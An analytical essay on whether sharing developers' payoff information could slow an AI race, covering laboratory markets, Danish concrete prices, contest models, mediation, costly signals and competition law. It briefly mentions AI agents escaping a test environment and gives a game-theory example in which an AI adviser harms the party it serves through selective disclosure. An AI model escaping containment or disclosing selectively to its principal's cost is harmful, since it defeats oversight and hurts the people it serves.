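Researchers who can't recruit the heads of AI companies might use language models in their place. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player race and compared them with the human participants.

In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but seems to have reached it differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

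An average can also hide opposite behavior at different risk levels. Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. People varied much more at every risk level. Pham and colleagues roughly sorted human play into four patterns. The two most common covered 39 and 50 percent of participants, and GPT-5-nano followed the more cautious of these two in 99 percent of cases.

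Changing a model's assigned character from the most cautious of six levels to the boldest raised its rate of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost uncorrelated with unsafe choices (a correlation of −0.015).

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's play if P meant safe but not if Q did. Larger models may do better on such tests.

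These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for developers. Suppose an analyst tells one copy of a model that it runs cautious Alder and another that it runs bold Birch. If Birch then rushes, that mostly reflects the analyst's description of Birch. Simulated players may also be too alike. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races, one hostile player in 100 can be enough to make everyone arm, and an analyst whose simulation lacked that player would miss the danger. Language models could still help an analyst find moves that nobody had thought of, as long as nobody treats how often a move appears in the simulation as a forecast.

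### Knowing the market and watching rivals

Economists have run experiments that vary what rivals know. *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1999) studied markets with four firms, each run by a person who repeatedly chose how much to produce. The details and figures here come from the paper's 1997 draft.

The price was 100 minus the firms' total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. The four firms would have earned the most together by producing 49.5 units in total. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, they would produce 79.2. At 99, the price would equal the cost and no firm would make a profit. Higher output therefore means stronger competition. The experiment had five information conditions with six markets each, and each market ran for 40 rounds.

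| What players knew about demand and costs | Could they see each rival's output and profit? | Average total output, last 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | No, only rivals' combined output | 84 |
| Everything | Yes | 91 |
| Only the general conditions | Yes | 105 |
| Nothing | No | 102 |
| Nothing | Yes | 147 |

Players competed less fiercely when they knew more about demand and costs, but more fiercely when they could see each rival's output and profit. These differences were all statistically significant, although Huck and colleagues left out one market in the third row, where a player kept producing the maximum.

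Huck and colleagues explain the second effect by imitation. Suppose all four firms produce the equilibrium amount of 19.8 and earn 392 each. If one raises its output to 24.8, the price falls and its profit drops to 367. But the other three now earn only 293 each, so the firm that raised its output looks the most successful. If the others copy it, everyone produces more and earns less. Only a minority of players seem to have copied the top earner so directly, but a few were probably enough to raise total output.

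AI developers could make the same mistake. A developer that sees a rival gain customers after an early release may release early too, even if releasing early reduced the rival's profits and made everyone less safe. The developer doesn't see what the rival would have earned by waiting.

The effect of knowing demand and costs has more to do with payoffs. The firms were identical and the players knew it, so a player who understood the market could work out what any outcome was worth to its rivals and to itself. This knowledge made competition less fierce, which fits the hope that understanding each other's payoffs would do the same for developers. However, the uninformed players didn't even know how their own profits depended on output, which probably explains much of the difference. Alder already knows roughly what it wants, so a shared payoff model would mainly give it information about Birch.

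In *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly* (2000), Huck, Normann and Oechssler later compared firms that could see each rival's actions and profits with firms that saw only averages of their rivals' actions. The more detailed information again led to more competition. Related experiments by other economists have had mixed results, perhaps because their designs differ in many small ways.

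### When Denmark published concrete prices

In October 1993, the Danish competition authority decided to publish what individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete. Sellers had public list prices but gave secret discounts, often of more than a quarter. The authority expected builders who could see the real prices to shop around and push them down.

Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that average prices of the two published grades instead rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent. The authority released the first figures, for January 1994, on 8 April. Between April and July, prices at four plants in and around Aarhus, Denmark, rose by 20 to 25 percent. The variation around the average price there shrank from as much as 30 percent to between 2 and 4 percent as the largest discounts disappeared.

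Albaek and colleagues think publication helped the sellers compete less. A seller offers a secret discount to win a customer without provoking its rivals. Once rivals can see the discount, they can match it, so the seller gains little from it.

They also considered whether a recovery in the building industry could explain the rise. Concrete production grew by almost 20 percent in 1994 but remained below its 1991 level. In 1987, when production was more than 50 percent higher, plants had used only about 41 percent of their capacity and delivery lorries about 62 percent. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper. A shortage or a rise in costs therefore seems unlikely.

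The differences between regions are some of the best evidence for their explanation. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the authority published figures for firms that together held almost the whole local market. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where plants were so far apart that many may have had no close rival to watch.

The study has large gaps. Albaek and colleagues had no figures for regions where prices weren't published. They also had none from before January 1994, because the authority refused to release its earlier data. They therefore can't rule out that prices would have risen anyway. They mention two studies of American railways, which found that freight rates rose after Congress made railways disclose the terms of individual contracts. The Danish authority stopped publishing concrete prices in December 1996,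 after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by going up.

The Danish sellers and the laboratory firms reacted in opposite ways to detailed information about their rivals. One likely reason is that the Danish sellers expected to face the same few rivals for years, so they had more to gain from restraint than strangers who met for 40 rounds. They also saw prices but not profits, so they couldn't tell which rival was doing best and copy it. And they already understood their market, whereas the laboratory players who competed hardest knew nothing about theirs. No study here tests which of these differences matters most. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, describe a similar split in economic research, in which shared information can help firms plan and buyers choose, but can also raise prices through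 collusion.

### From softer prices to slower races

Information could soften price competition and slow a race in the same way, by helping firms notice sooner when a rival stops holding back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

For example, suppose Alder and Birch receive the prisoner's dilemma payoffs every month for a year and both start by holding back. If Alder stops holding back, it gets 4 a month instead of 3 until Birch notices, and then 2 instead of 3 for the rest of the year. If Birch notices after three months, Alder gains 3 and then loses 9, so it does better to keep holding back. If Birch takes eight months, Alder gains 8 and loses only 4.

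But the evidence from concrete doesn't prove that a race would slow down too. A concrete seller can match a rival's discount on the next order, and a customer lost this month may come back the next, but a developer can't always recover from a rival's early release. If a three-month lead in automated AI research kept growing, Birch would have no effective way to respond after discovering that Alder had released early. News of Alder's preparations would then give Birch a reason to rush its own release.

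The Danish authority also published actions, not payoffs. The concrete sellers presumably had a good idea that their rivals wanted more profit but could not see their secret discounts. A shared payoff model could show Alder that Birch prefers a joint delay, but not whether Birch is secretly preparing a release. To get the same effect as in Denmark, developers would need evidence that their rivals were actually delaying their releases.

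Softer price competition could speed up a race by making first place more valuable. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the gain from rushing past a rival that holds is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. If the winner's payoff A is 10, the loser's payoff B is 2, x is 0.25 and c is 2.5, the gain is −0.5, so each side holds if the other does. If higher prices raise the winner's payoff to 14 but leave the loser's at 2, the gain becomes 0.5 and both sides rush. If higher prices raise both payoffs by 4, the gain stays at −0.5. So the effect on the race depends on whether the firm that comes second also benefits from higher prices.

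Restraint among rivals can harm outsiders or help them. Danish builders paid more because sellers competed less, while people outside AI companies might be safer if developers released their systems later. A competition authority and a safety regulator could therefore disagree about whether the same exchange of information was a success.

### Sharing what a prize is worth

A contest for a single prize resembles an AI race more closely than a market for concrete does. In the contests that Kovenock and colleagues model, sharing information lowers effort when the prize's value to each firm is independent of its value to the others, and raises effort when the prize is worth the same to all of them.

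An invented example shows where the difference comes from. Two firms compete for a prize. The firm that puts in more effort wins, and neither gets its effort back. Each firm privately has a number that is equally likely to be 2 or 10. If values are separate, that number is what winning is worth to the firm. If the value is common, the number is an estimate, and the prize is worth the average of the two estimates to whichever firm wins. The table below gives the two firms' expected total effort.

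| The firms' numbers | Not shared | Shared, separate values | Shared, common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 10 | 4 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 10 and 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Average over all pairs | 4 | 3.6 | 6 |

Without sharing, the firms behave the same way whether values are separate or common. After sharing, equally matched firms always try harder, because each knows the other is as keen as itself. The two cases differ only when one firm's number is low and the other's is high. If values are separate, the firm with the low value mostly gives up, so its rival can relax. If the value is common, both firms learn that the prize is worth 6, and together they spend an average of 6 competing for it.

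The firms' incentives to share information also differ. In this example, sharing leaves average profits unchanged when values are separate and reduces them to zero when the value is common. Kovenock and colleagues similarly conclude that an industry-wide agreement to share information is possible in the first case but not in the second. This suggests that AI developers would more easily agree to disclose how much they mind a particular rival winning than to pool their estimates of the market. But in both cases a firm deciding alone does better by keeping its information to itself, so even the easier kind of sharing would need an agreement.

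The small fall in average effort, from 4 to 3.6, combines a large fall in unequal pairs with a large rise in pairs of keen firms. If the danger from an AI race grows much faster than effort, sharing could reduce average effort but increase average danger. For example, if danger is proportional to the square of the total effort in the table, average danger rises from about 20 to 27 when firms with separate values share.

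### Role-playing exercises

Role-playing exercises include many things that simple games leave out, such as negotiation, espionage and domestic politics. In one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, participants play the leaders of governments and technology companies that are developing advanced AI. The players negotiate with one another and decide what to build, and facilitators present the consequences.

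*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what facilitators learned from 43 games over four years. Races between players tended to make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered because a lead is worth less if a rival can steal the system behind it. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

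The fragile agreements suggest that players can see a common interest in restraint and still struggle to act on it. The players may not have trusted each other's aims, or they may have trusted those aims but had no way to check compliance. A shared payoff model could help with the first problem but not the second.

It is hard to know how much of this would carry over to real developers. The designers decide how quickly AI progresses and how dangerous it is, so when racing ends badly in a game, the outcome may partly reflect their views. Participants lose nothing if the simulated world ends, and people who attend a workshop on AI risk may be unusually worried about it or unusually keen to cooperate. The published lessons also come from the facilitators' experience, not from controlled comparisons between games.

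Facilitators could make such a comparison by giving players in half the games an accurate summary of every side's aims. If agreements lasted in 50 percent of games without the summary and 70 percent with it, a study would need roughly 90 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The total, roughly 180 games, is about four times as many as the facilitators ran in four years.

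## Who sees the model and whether its inputs can be trusted

Outsiders can infer only part of what a developer wants from its releases and accounts, so a shared payoff model would have to rely partly on what developers report about themselves. A developer that knows its rivals will read its report has a reason to slant it. Which way Birch would slant its report depends on how Alder responds to a rival that rushes.

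### Looking patient and looking reckless

Suppose Birch has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and Alder has those of the assurance game. If Alder knows Birch's payoffs, both rush and Birch gets 2. If Birch can convince Alder that it also has assurance-game payoffs, Alder holds, Birch rushes, and Birch gets 4.

A developer can gain from the opposite lie in a game of chicken, where the worst outcome for both developers is that both rush. Suppose each gets 4 from rushing alone, 3 from a joint delay, 2 from holding while its rival rushes, and 1 if both rush. A developer's best response to a rival that rushes is now to hold, unlike in either of the earlier tables. If Birch reports prisoner's dilemma payoffs, Alder expects it to rush no matter what, so Alder holds and Birch gets 4. Alder can tell the same lie, and if each expects the other to hold, both rush and get 1.

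The model's operator therefore can't correct for dishonesty by assuming every developer is slightly more hostile than it claims. But a single shared entry limits how Birch can misrepresent itself. Birch might want to look patient to Alder and reckless to a third developer, Cedar. It could do that in private briefings, but not in a document they both read.

Birch can also mislead Alder without lying. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) studies a cautious player that always picks the action with the best guaranteed payoff. In one example, its opponent truthfully reveals what it would do at one later point. This raises the guaranteed payoff of one action, so the cautious player switches to it, and the opponent gets 3 instead of 2. Birch could likewise prove that it would wait until the end of June if Alder did, but leave out its plans for July. An operator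 would have to check for omissions as well as false statements.

### Signals that cost something

A statement is more believable when the speaker gives something up to make it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they compare four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Possible version for a developer |
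|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens later | Cancelling a profitable product |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens | Paying for outside inspections every year |
| Tying hands | Later, only if the signaller breaks its word | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Reducible cost | At once, but recoverable by keeping its word | A deposit held by a third party |

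Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs work badly here, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from lulling its rivals and so will accept costs at least as large. The problem is milder in the two payoff tables, where both types gain equally. Persuading an assurance-type Alder to hold raises Birch's payoff from 2 to 4, whether Birch is an assurance player that will hold too or a prisoner's dilemma player that will rush. Either type would therefore give up as much as 2 to look patient, and Alder would learn nothing about Birch's type from the sacrifice. If rushing alone were worth 5 to the prisoner's dilemma type, that type would give up as much as 3, more than the assurance type would.

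A deposit does better because the two types differ in whether they expect to lose it. Suppose Birch loses its deposit if it rushes while Alder holds. With a deposit of 0.5, a Birch with prisoner's dilemma payoffs gets 3.5 from rushing past Alder and 3 from holding, so it still rushes. With a deposit of 1.5, it gets only 2.5 from rushing, so it holds, and Alder no longer needs to know which type Birch is. The larger deposit works by changing Birch's payoffs, as a binding agreement would, and a shared model would then have to include the new payoffs.

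The deposit has to grow with the prize. If a lead in automated AI research made rushing alone worth 40 instead of 4, Birch would hold only if its deposit exceeded 37. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They consider it especially hard for promises backed only by reputation, because a state that became dominant might stop caring what others think of it. They also describe a type shift problem. Birch's present leaders may be sincere, but they could change their minds or lose their jobs before the promise matters.

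Patell and Guest rate reducible costs among the more promising signals, though escrow is unfamiliar in relations between states. Companies often use escrow and can sue one another, so they might find deposits easier to arrange than states would. But a contract in which competitors penalise each other for releasing early may be illegal.

A more radical option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the feared behaviour difficult or impossible. It would completely reassure a rival who could verify it, but verification would require being sure both that the known AI systems lacked the dangerous ability or inclination and that no secret ones existed.

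### When silence becomes bad news

Birch may be able to prove its preferences to Alder, for example by sharing its own board minutes. Once some developers can do this, the others find it harder to stay silent about theirs.

Suppose Birch is equally likely to be one of four types, which would wait for Alder with probability 90, 60, 40 or 10 percent. The more Alder trusts Birch, the longer Alder delays, which benefits every type of Birch. If no type proves what it is, Alder estimates the probability that Birch will wait at 50 percent, the average. The 90 percent type does better by proving its type. Alder then knows that a silent Birch is one of the other three types, and lowers its estimate for a silent Birch to 37 percent. Now the 60 percent type does better by proving its type too, which lowers the estimate to 25 percent, and the 40 percent type then does the same. Only the 10 percent type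 stays silent, so Alder can infer its type.

Economists call this unravelling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces the idea to papers from the early 1980s and lists conditions under which unravelling fails. Proof may be expensive, or the audience may be unsure whether the silent party has any proof. If Birch's lawyers forbid it to show anyone its board minutes, Alder shouldn't read much into its silence.

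Mattsson and colleagues show that unravelling can harm the party that an honest adviser is trying to help. In their example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. The attacker chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
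|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

With no adviser, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. So it launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

The next version of the game adds an AI that knows the defender's type, can prove it publicly and whose only goal is to help the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI discloses this, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. The attacker knows that the AI would always disclose strength, so it takes silence to mean that the defender is weak. It then launches a major attack, and the weak defender gets −10. Before anyone knows its type, the defender's expected payoff is half of 3 plus half of −10, or −3.5.

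The AI does harm without lying or making a mistake, because it decides what to disclose after learning the defender's type and will then always help a strong defender. If it could commit in advance to saying nothing, the defender would get 2 again.

This game models an attack rather than an AI race. The attacker gains by hurting a weak defender, whereas Alder gains nothing from a disaster at Birch. The defender's type is its strength, which is closer to capability than to payoffs. The figure of −3.5 also depends on how bad a major attack is for a weak defender. The AI's presence lowers the defender's expected payoff only if a weak defender gets less than 1 from a major attack.

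The timing problem does carry over. An operator that decided whether to publish each developer's entry after seeing it would tend to publish the reassuring ones, so rivals would learn to read a missing entry as a threat. The operator would need to choose its publication rule before seeing any entries, and the developers would need to believe it couldn't change the rule later.

Unravelling might also start differently in a race. In the earlier population, three developers in ten have prisoner's dilemma payoffs and the rest have assurance payoffs. An assurance-type Birch gains nothing by proving its type, because an assurance-type Alder already trusts it enough to hold. But Birch would gain from seeing proof of Alder's type, because it could then avoid holding alone. It might therefore offer to prove its own type in exchange, and a rival that refused would look hostile. A voluntary scheme could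 then reveal as much as a compulsory one and cause the same extra rushes.

How far this would go is hard to predict. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies people who would rather not have their type fully known, such as a worker whose employer, knowing it, would offer the lowest wage the worker would accept. If these people can prove facts about their type, almost any outcome that an information designer could achieve is an equilibrium. But in some of these equilibria, the worker is worse off than if proof were impossible.

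### Four ways to share the model

An operator could publish the whole model, or two developers could swap their entries in private. A mediator, a trusted party that collects private information, could instead give each developer only advice. Or each developer could disclose its entry only to rivals that had made a suitable commitment.

| Arrangement | What Alder learns about Birch | What Cedar learns about Birch |
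|---|---|---|
| Publication to all | Its full entry | Its full entry |
| Exchange between Alder and Birch | Its full entry | At most that an exchange took place |
| Advice from a mediator | Only what it can infer from its own advice | Only what it can infer from its own advice |
| Conditional disclosure | Its entry, if Alder's commitment meets Birch's terms | Its entry, if Cedar's commitment meets Birch's terms |

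Publishing the model comes closest to making payoffs common knowledge, but it sends a public signal that can synchronise developers' releases. It would also show governments, customers and hostile hackers what each developer fears most.

Private exchange works well for two developers but badly for more. If Alder and Birch learn that both would wait, each may still rush because it fears that a third developer, Cedar, will. Three developers can cover every pair with three exchanges, but ten would need 45. Even then, Alder wouldn't know whether what Birch saw of Cedar had reassured Birch, so Alder might still expect Birch to rush.

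#### Advice from a mediator

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows how a mediator can use secrecy to prevent wars. Two states dispute something worth 1, and each knows whether it is strong or weak but not whether the other is. In this example, which applies the paper's formulas to invented numbers, each state has a 60 percent chance of being strong, and war destroys a fifth of the value. Equally matched states each expect 0.4 from fighting. When a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state expects 0.7 and the weak one 0.1.

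A strong state that knew its rival was weak would refuse an equal split. A weak state therefore has a reason to bluff, and something has to deter it. The best mediator hears from each state in private and then acts as follows:

- If both say they are weak, it proposes an equal split.
- If one says it is strong and the other weak, it proposes 0.7 and 0.3 two thirds of the time, and an equal split otherwise.
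- If both say they are strong, it proposes an equal split four times in nine. Otherwise it walks away, and they fight.

When a strong state receives a proposal for an equal split, it thinks there is a one in three chance that its rival is weak. Fighting would then bring it 0.5 on average, the same as the split, so it loses nothing by accepting. War breaks out in 20 percent of cases, and a judge with the power to enforce a settlement could not lower that rate. If the states told each other their types directly and honestly, the best arrangement would lead to war in 30 percent of cases. The mediator can deter bluffing with fewer wars because a weak state is more willing to admit its weakness to a mediator that may keep it secret.

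This result is encouraging for an advice-only model, but the mediator must be willing to quit and let two strong states fight. A safety institute would find it hard to quit when two developers had just said they were determined to rush. If the developers expected it to keep mediating, they would have less reason to be honest. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to quitting.

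The private information in their model is also about strength. They note that Fey and Ramsay, who modelled uncertainty about how costly each side finds war, saw no advantage in private mediation over direct talks. The cost of war is part of a side's payoff, while strength resembles a developer's capability. A confidential mediator may therefore be more useful for sharing information about who is ahead than about what each developer wants. It could still help in other ways, since private recommendations sometimes support restraint even when everyone already knows the payoffs.

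#### Disclosure with conditions

Proving one fact often reveals another. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other side could then attack. So the country keeps the inspectors out. The other side assumes the country is probably weak and offers too little, and they fight.

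The country would be safe if it could wait to admit inspectors until the other side had bound itself to a fair settlement and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players who can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on one another's commitments can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each at least as well off as it would be if the others united to punish it. Birch has a similar problem if the documents that prove its patience also reveal how close it is to release. It could wait to show them to Alder until Alder had committed not to bring its own release forward.

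If each side waits to see what the other will do, neither may ever decide. DiGiovanni and Clifton address this with computer programs that simulate each other. In the simplest version, a program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The small probability ensures that the chain of simulations ends, but it also makes it possible to gain a little by cheating. In their version for private information, if that probability is 1 percent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

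DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for this. Showing a rival the code that governs a decision could also expose secrets in that code. They suggest that copies of two AI agents could inspect each other in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if either tries to take out anything forbidden. Lawyers for both developers could do a cruder version of this by reading the documents in a locked room and reporting only whether each developer had met the other's conditions.

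#### When one side can simulate the other

A shared payoff model predicts what Birch will do from what it wants, whereas an accurate simulation of Birch would show its decision directly. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other.

In their main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000, but it could take all her savings. If she can't simulate the AI, she expects to be robbed and walks away. If she can simulate it for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she does so with probability 5/6 and the company cheats 7 percent of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

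Simulation can also remove the bad equilibrium of the assurance game. If Alder always simulates Birch and then chooses its best response, Birch knows that Alder will match whatever Birch does. Birch gets 4 by holding and 2 by rushing, so it holds.

In chicken, the same ability hurts Alder, the player that has it. Birch can decide to rush, knowing that Alder will foresee this and hold. Alder therefore loses its preferred equilibrium, in which it rushes and Birch holds. Kovařík and colleagues give another game in which free simulation creates a new equilibrium that lowers the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1, even though simulating is optional.

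Both players can also lose when one can simulate the other. In one of their examples, two people could earn 100 each by starting a business together. But if one could simulate the other well enough to learn a password, that person would steal the other's profits, so the other refuses to start the business. Developers might similarly turn down joint safety work if it would let a rival reproduce their unreleased methods.

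These results assume perfect simulation of a player that can't tell it is being simulated. A developer could hand over fake code or change the code later. Companies are also harder to simulate than programs, and language models playing executives are a poor substitute.

### What competition law allows

Competitors who share a payoff model would be telling each other what they want and perhaps what they plan. Competition authorities usually try to stop such exchanges because the information can help companies raise prices or restrict supply.

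The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat sharing future intentions on prices or output as one of the most serious kinds of information exchange. A company can break the rules just by accepting such information from a rival without objecting, and passing the information through a third party is no defence. Old or aggregated data is safer, and companies can reduce the risk by having an independent trustee handle sensitive material.

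Companies that cooperate for a good purpose can still be fined. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after their legitimate work together on cleaner exhausts turned into an agreement not to do better than the law required.

In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a coordinated slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act softens the treatment of joint research but offers only partial protection. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical commentary by the newsletter aicentral, reports that the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024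 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026, but had not issued any by the time of writing.

Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a slowdown. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who says competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the labs would have done better to talk about developing common safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful.

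The four arrangements carry different legal risks, and those that reveal more are not always riskier. A mediator that tells Alder and Birch to "hold until June" discloses almost nothing about their payoffs, but it coordinates their release dates, which is exactly the legal concern. A published statement of how much Birch fears an accident reveals more about Birch but is probably legally safer, because it contains no plan and Birch makes it alone.

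Companies can still be sued over public statements. Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية* reports a lawsuit in California that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX AI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The suit cites the events of 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would give paying subscribers less for their money. These are allegations, but they may make executives more careful about saying they would wait if their rivals did.

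### Attempts to change the rules in 2026

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. These positions are compatible if the talks concern technical safety and the waiver would also cover the pace of development. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the talks appeared to be about safety rather than a broad agreement to slow down.

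The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thinks they want protection from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. His objection also applies to a shared payoff model, because if only the three largest developers could consult it, they could use it to coordinate against everyone else.

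Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a more open attitude at the Justice Department, whose antitrust head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Companies can also ask the department to review a planned collaboration before it starts. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But the statement distinguishes such information from prices, output and strategic plans, and Mondaq points out that it doesn't necessarily resolve whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

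US Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable reports that lawmakers added it to the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would let Birch warn Alder that its agents had escaped from a test environment, but it is not clear that Birch could also say how long it was prepared to delay its next model.

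### The nearest existing practices

No developer, institute or government seems to have built a shared payoff model or publicly proposed one for rivals to consult together. This is hard to confirm, because rivals could keep such a model secret and a proposal might use a different name. The closest existing practices involve sharing information about dangers, capabilities or conduct.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an agreement under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such sharing helps Alder fix a flaw that Birch has found, but it doesn't show whether Birch would wait for the fix. Members could have the forum collect payoff information too, but outsiders might not trust it as a mediator because the members own and fund it.

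OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to a Bloomberg report that Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites. Their interests clearly coincide there, so their agreement to share information about a common opponent is only weak evidence that they would reveal how much they mind losing to one another.

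Embedded outside evaluators are probably the best starting point. Holland & Knight describe Amodei's proposal as giving organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, continuing access to a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices, much like an employee's. An evaluator at both Alder and Birch could see whether each was holding back, which no payoff model can show. It might also hear how staff talk about rivals and deadlines when they aren't addressing investors.

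But the evaluator's job would be to check safety, and Birch might stop being candid if it thought Alder would hear about its motives. In a first trial, the evaluator could therefore provide much less than a full payoff table. Birch's board could resolve to delay a particular model for three months if Alder verifiably did the same, and the evaluator could confirm to Alder that the resolution was genuine. Even this would tell a competitor about a future release, so the companies would be wise to ask the Justice Department for a review first.
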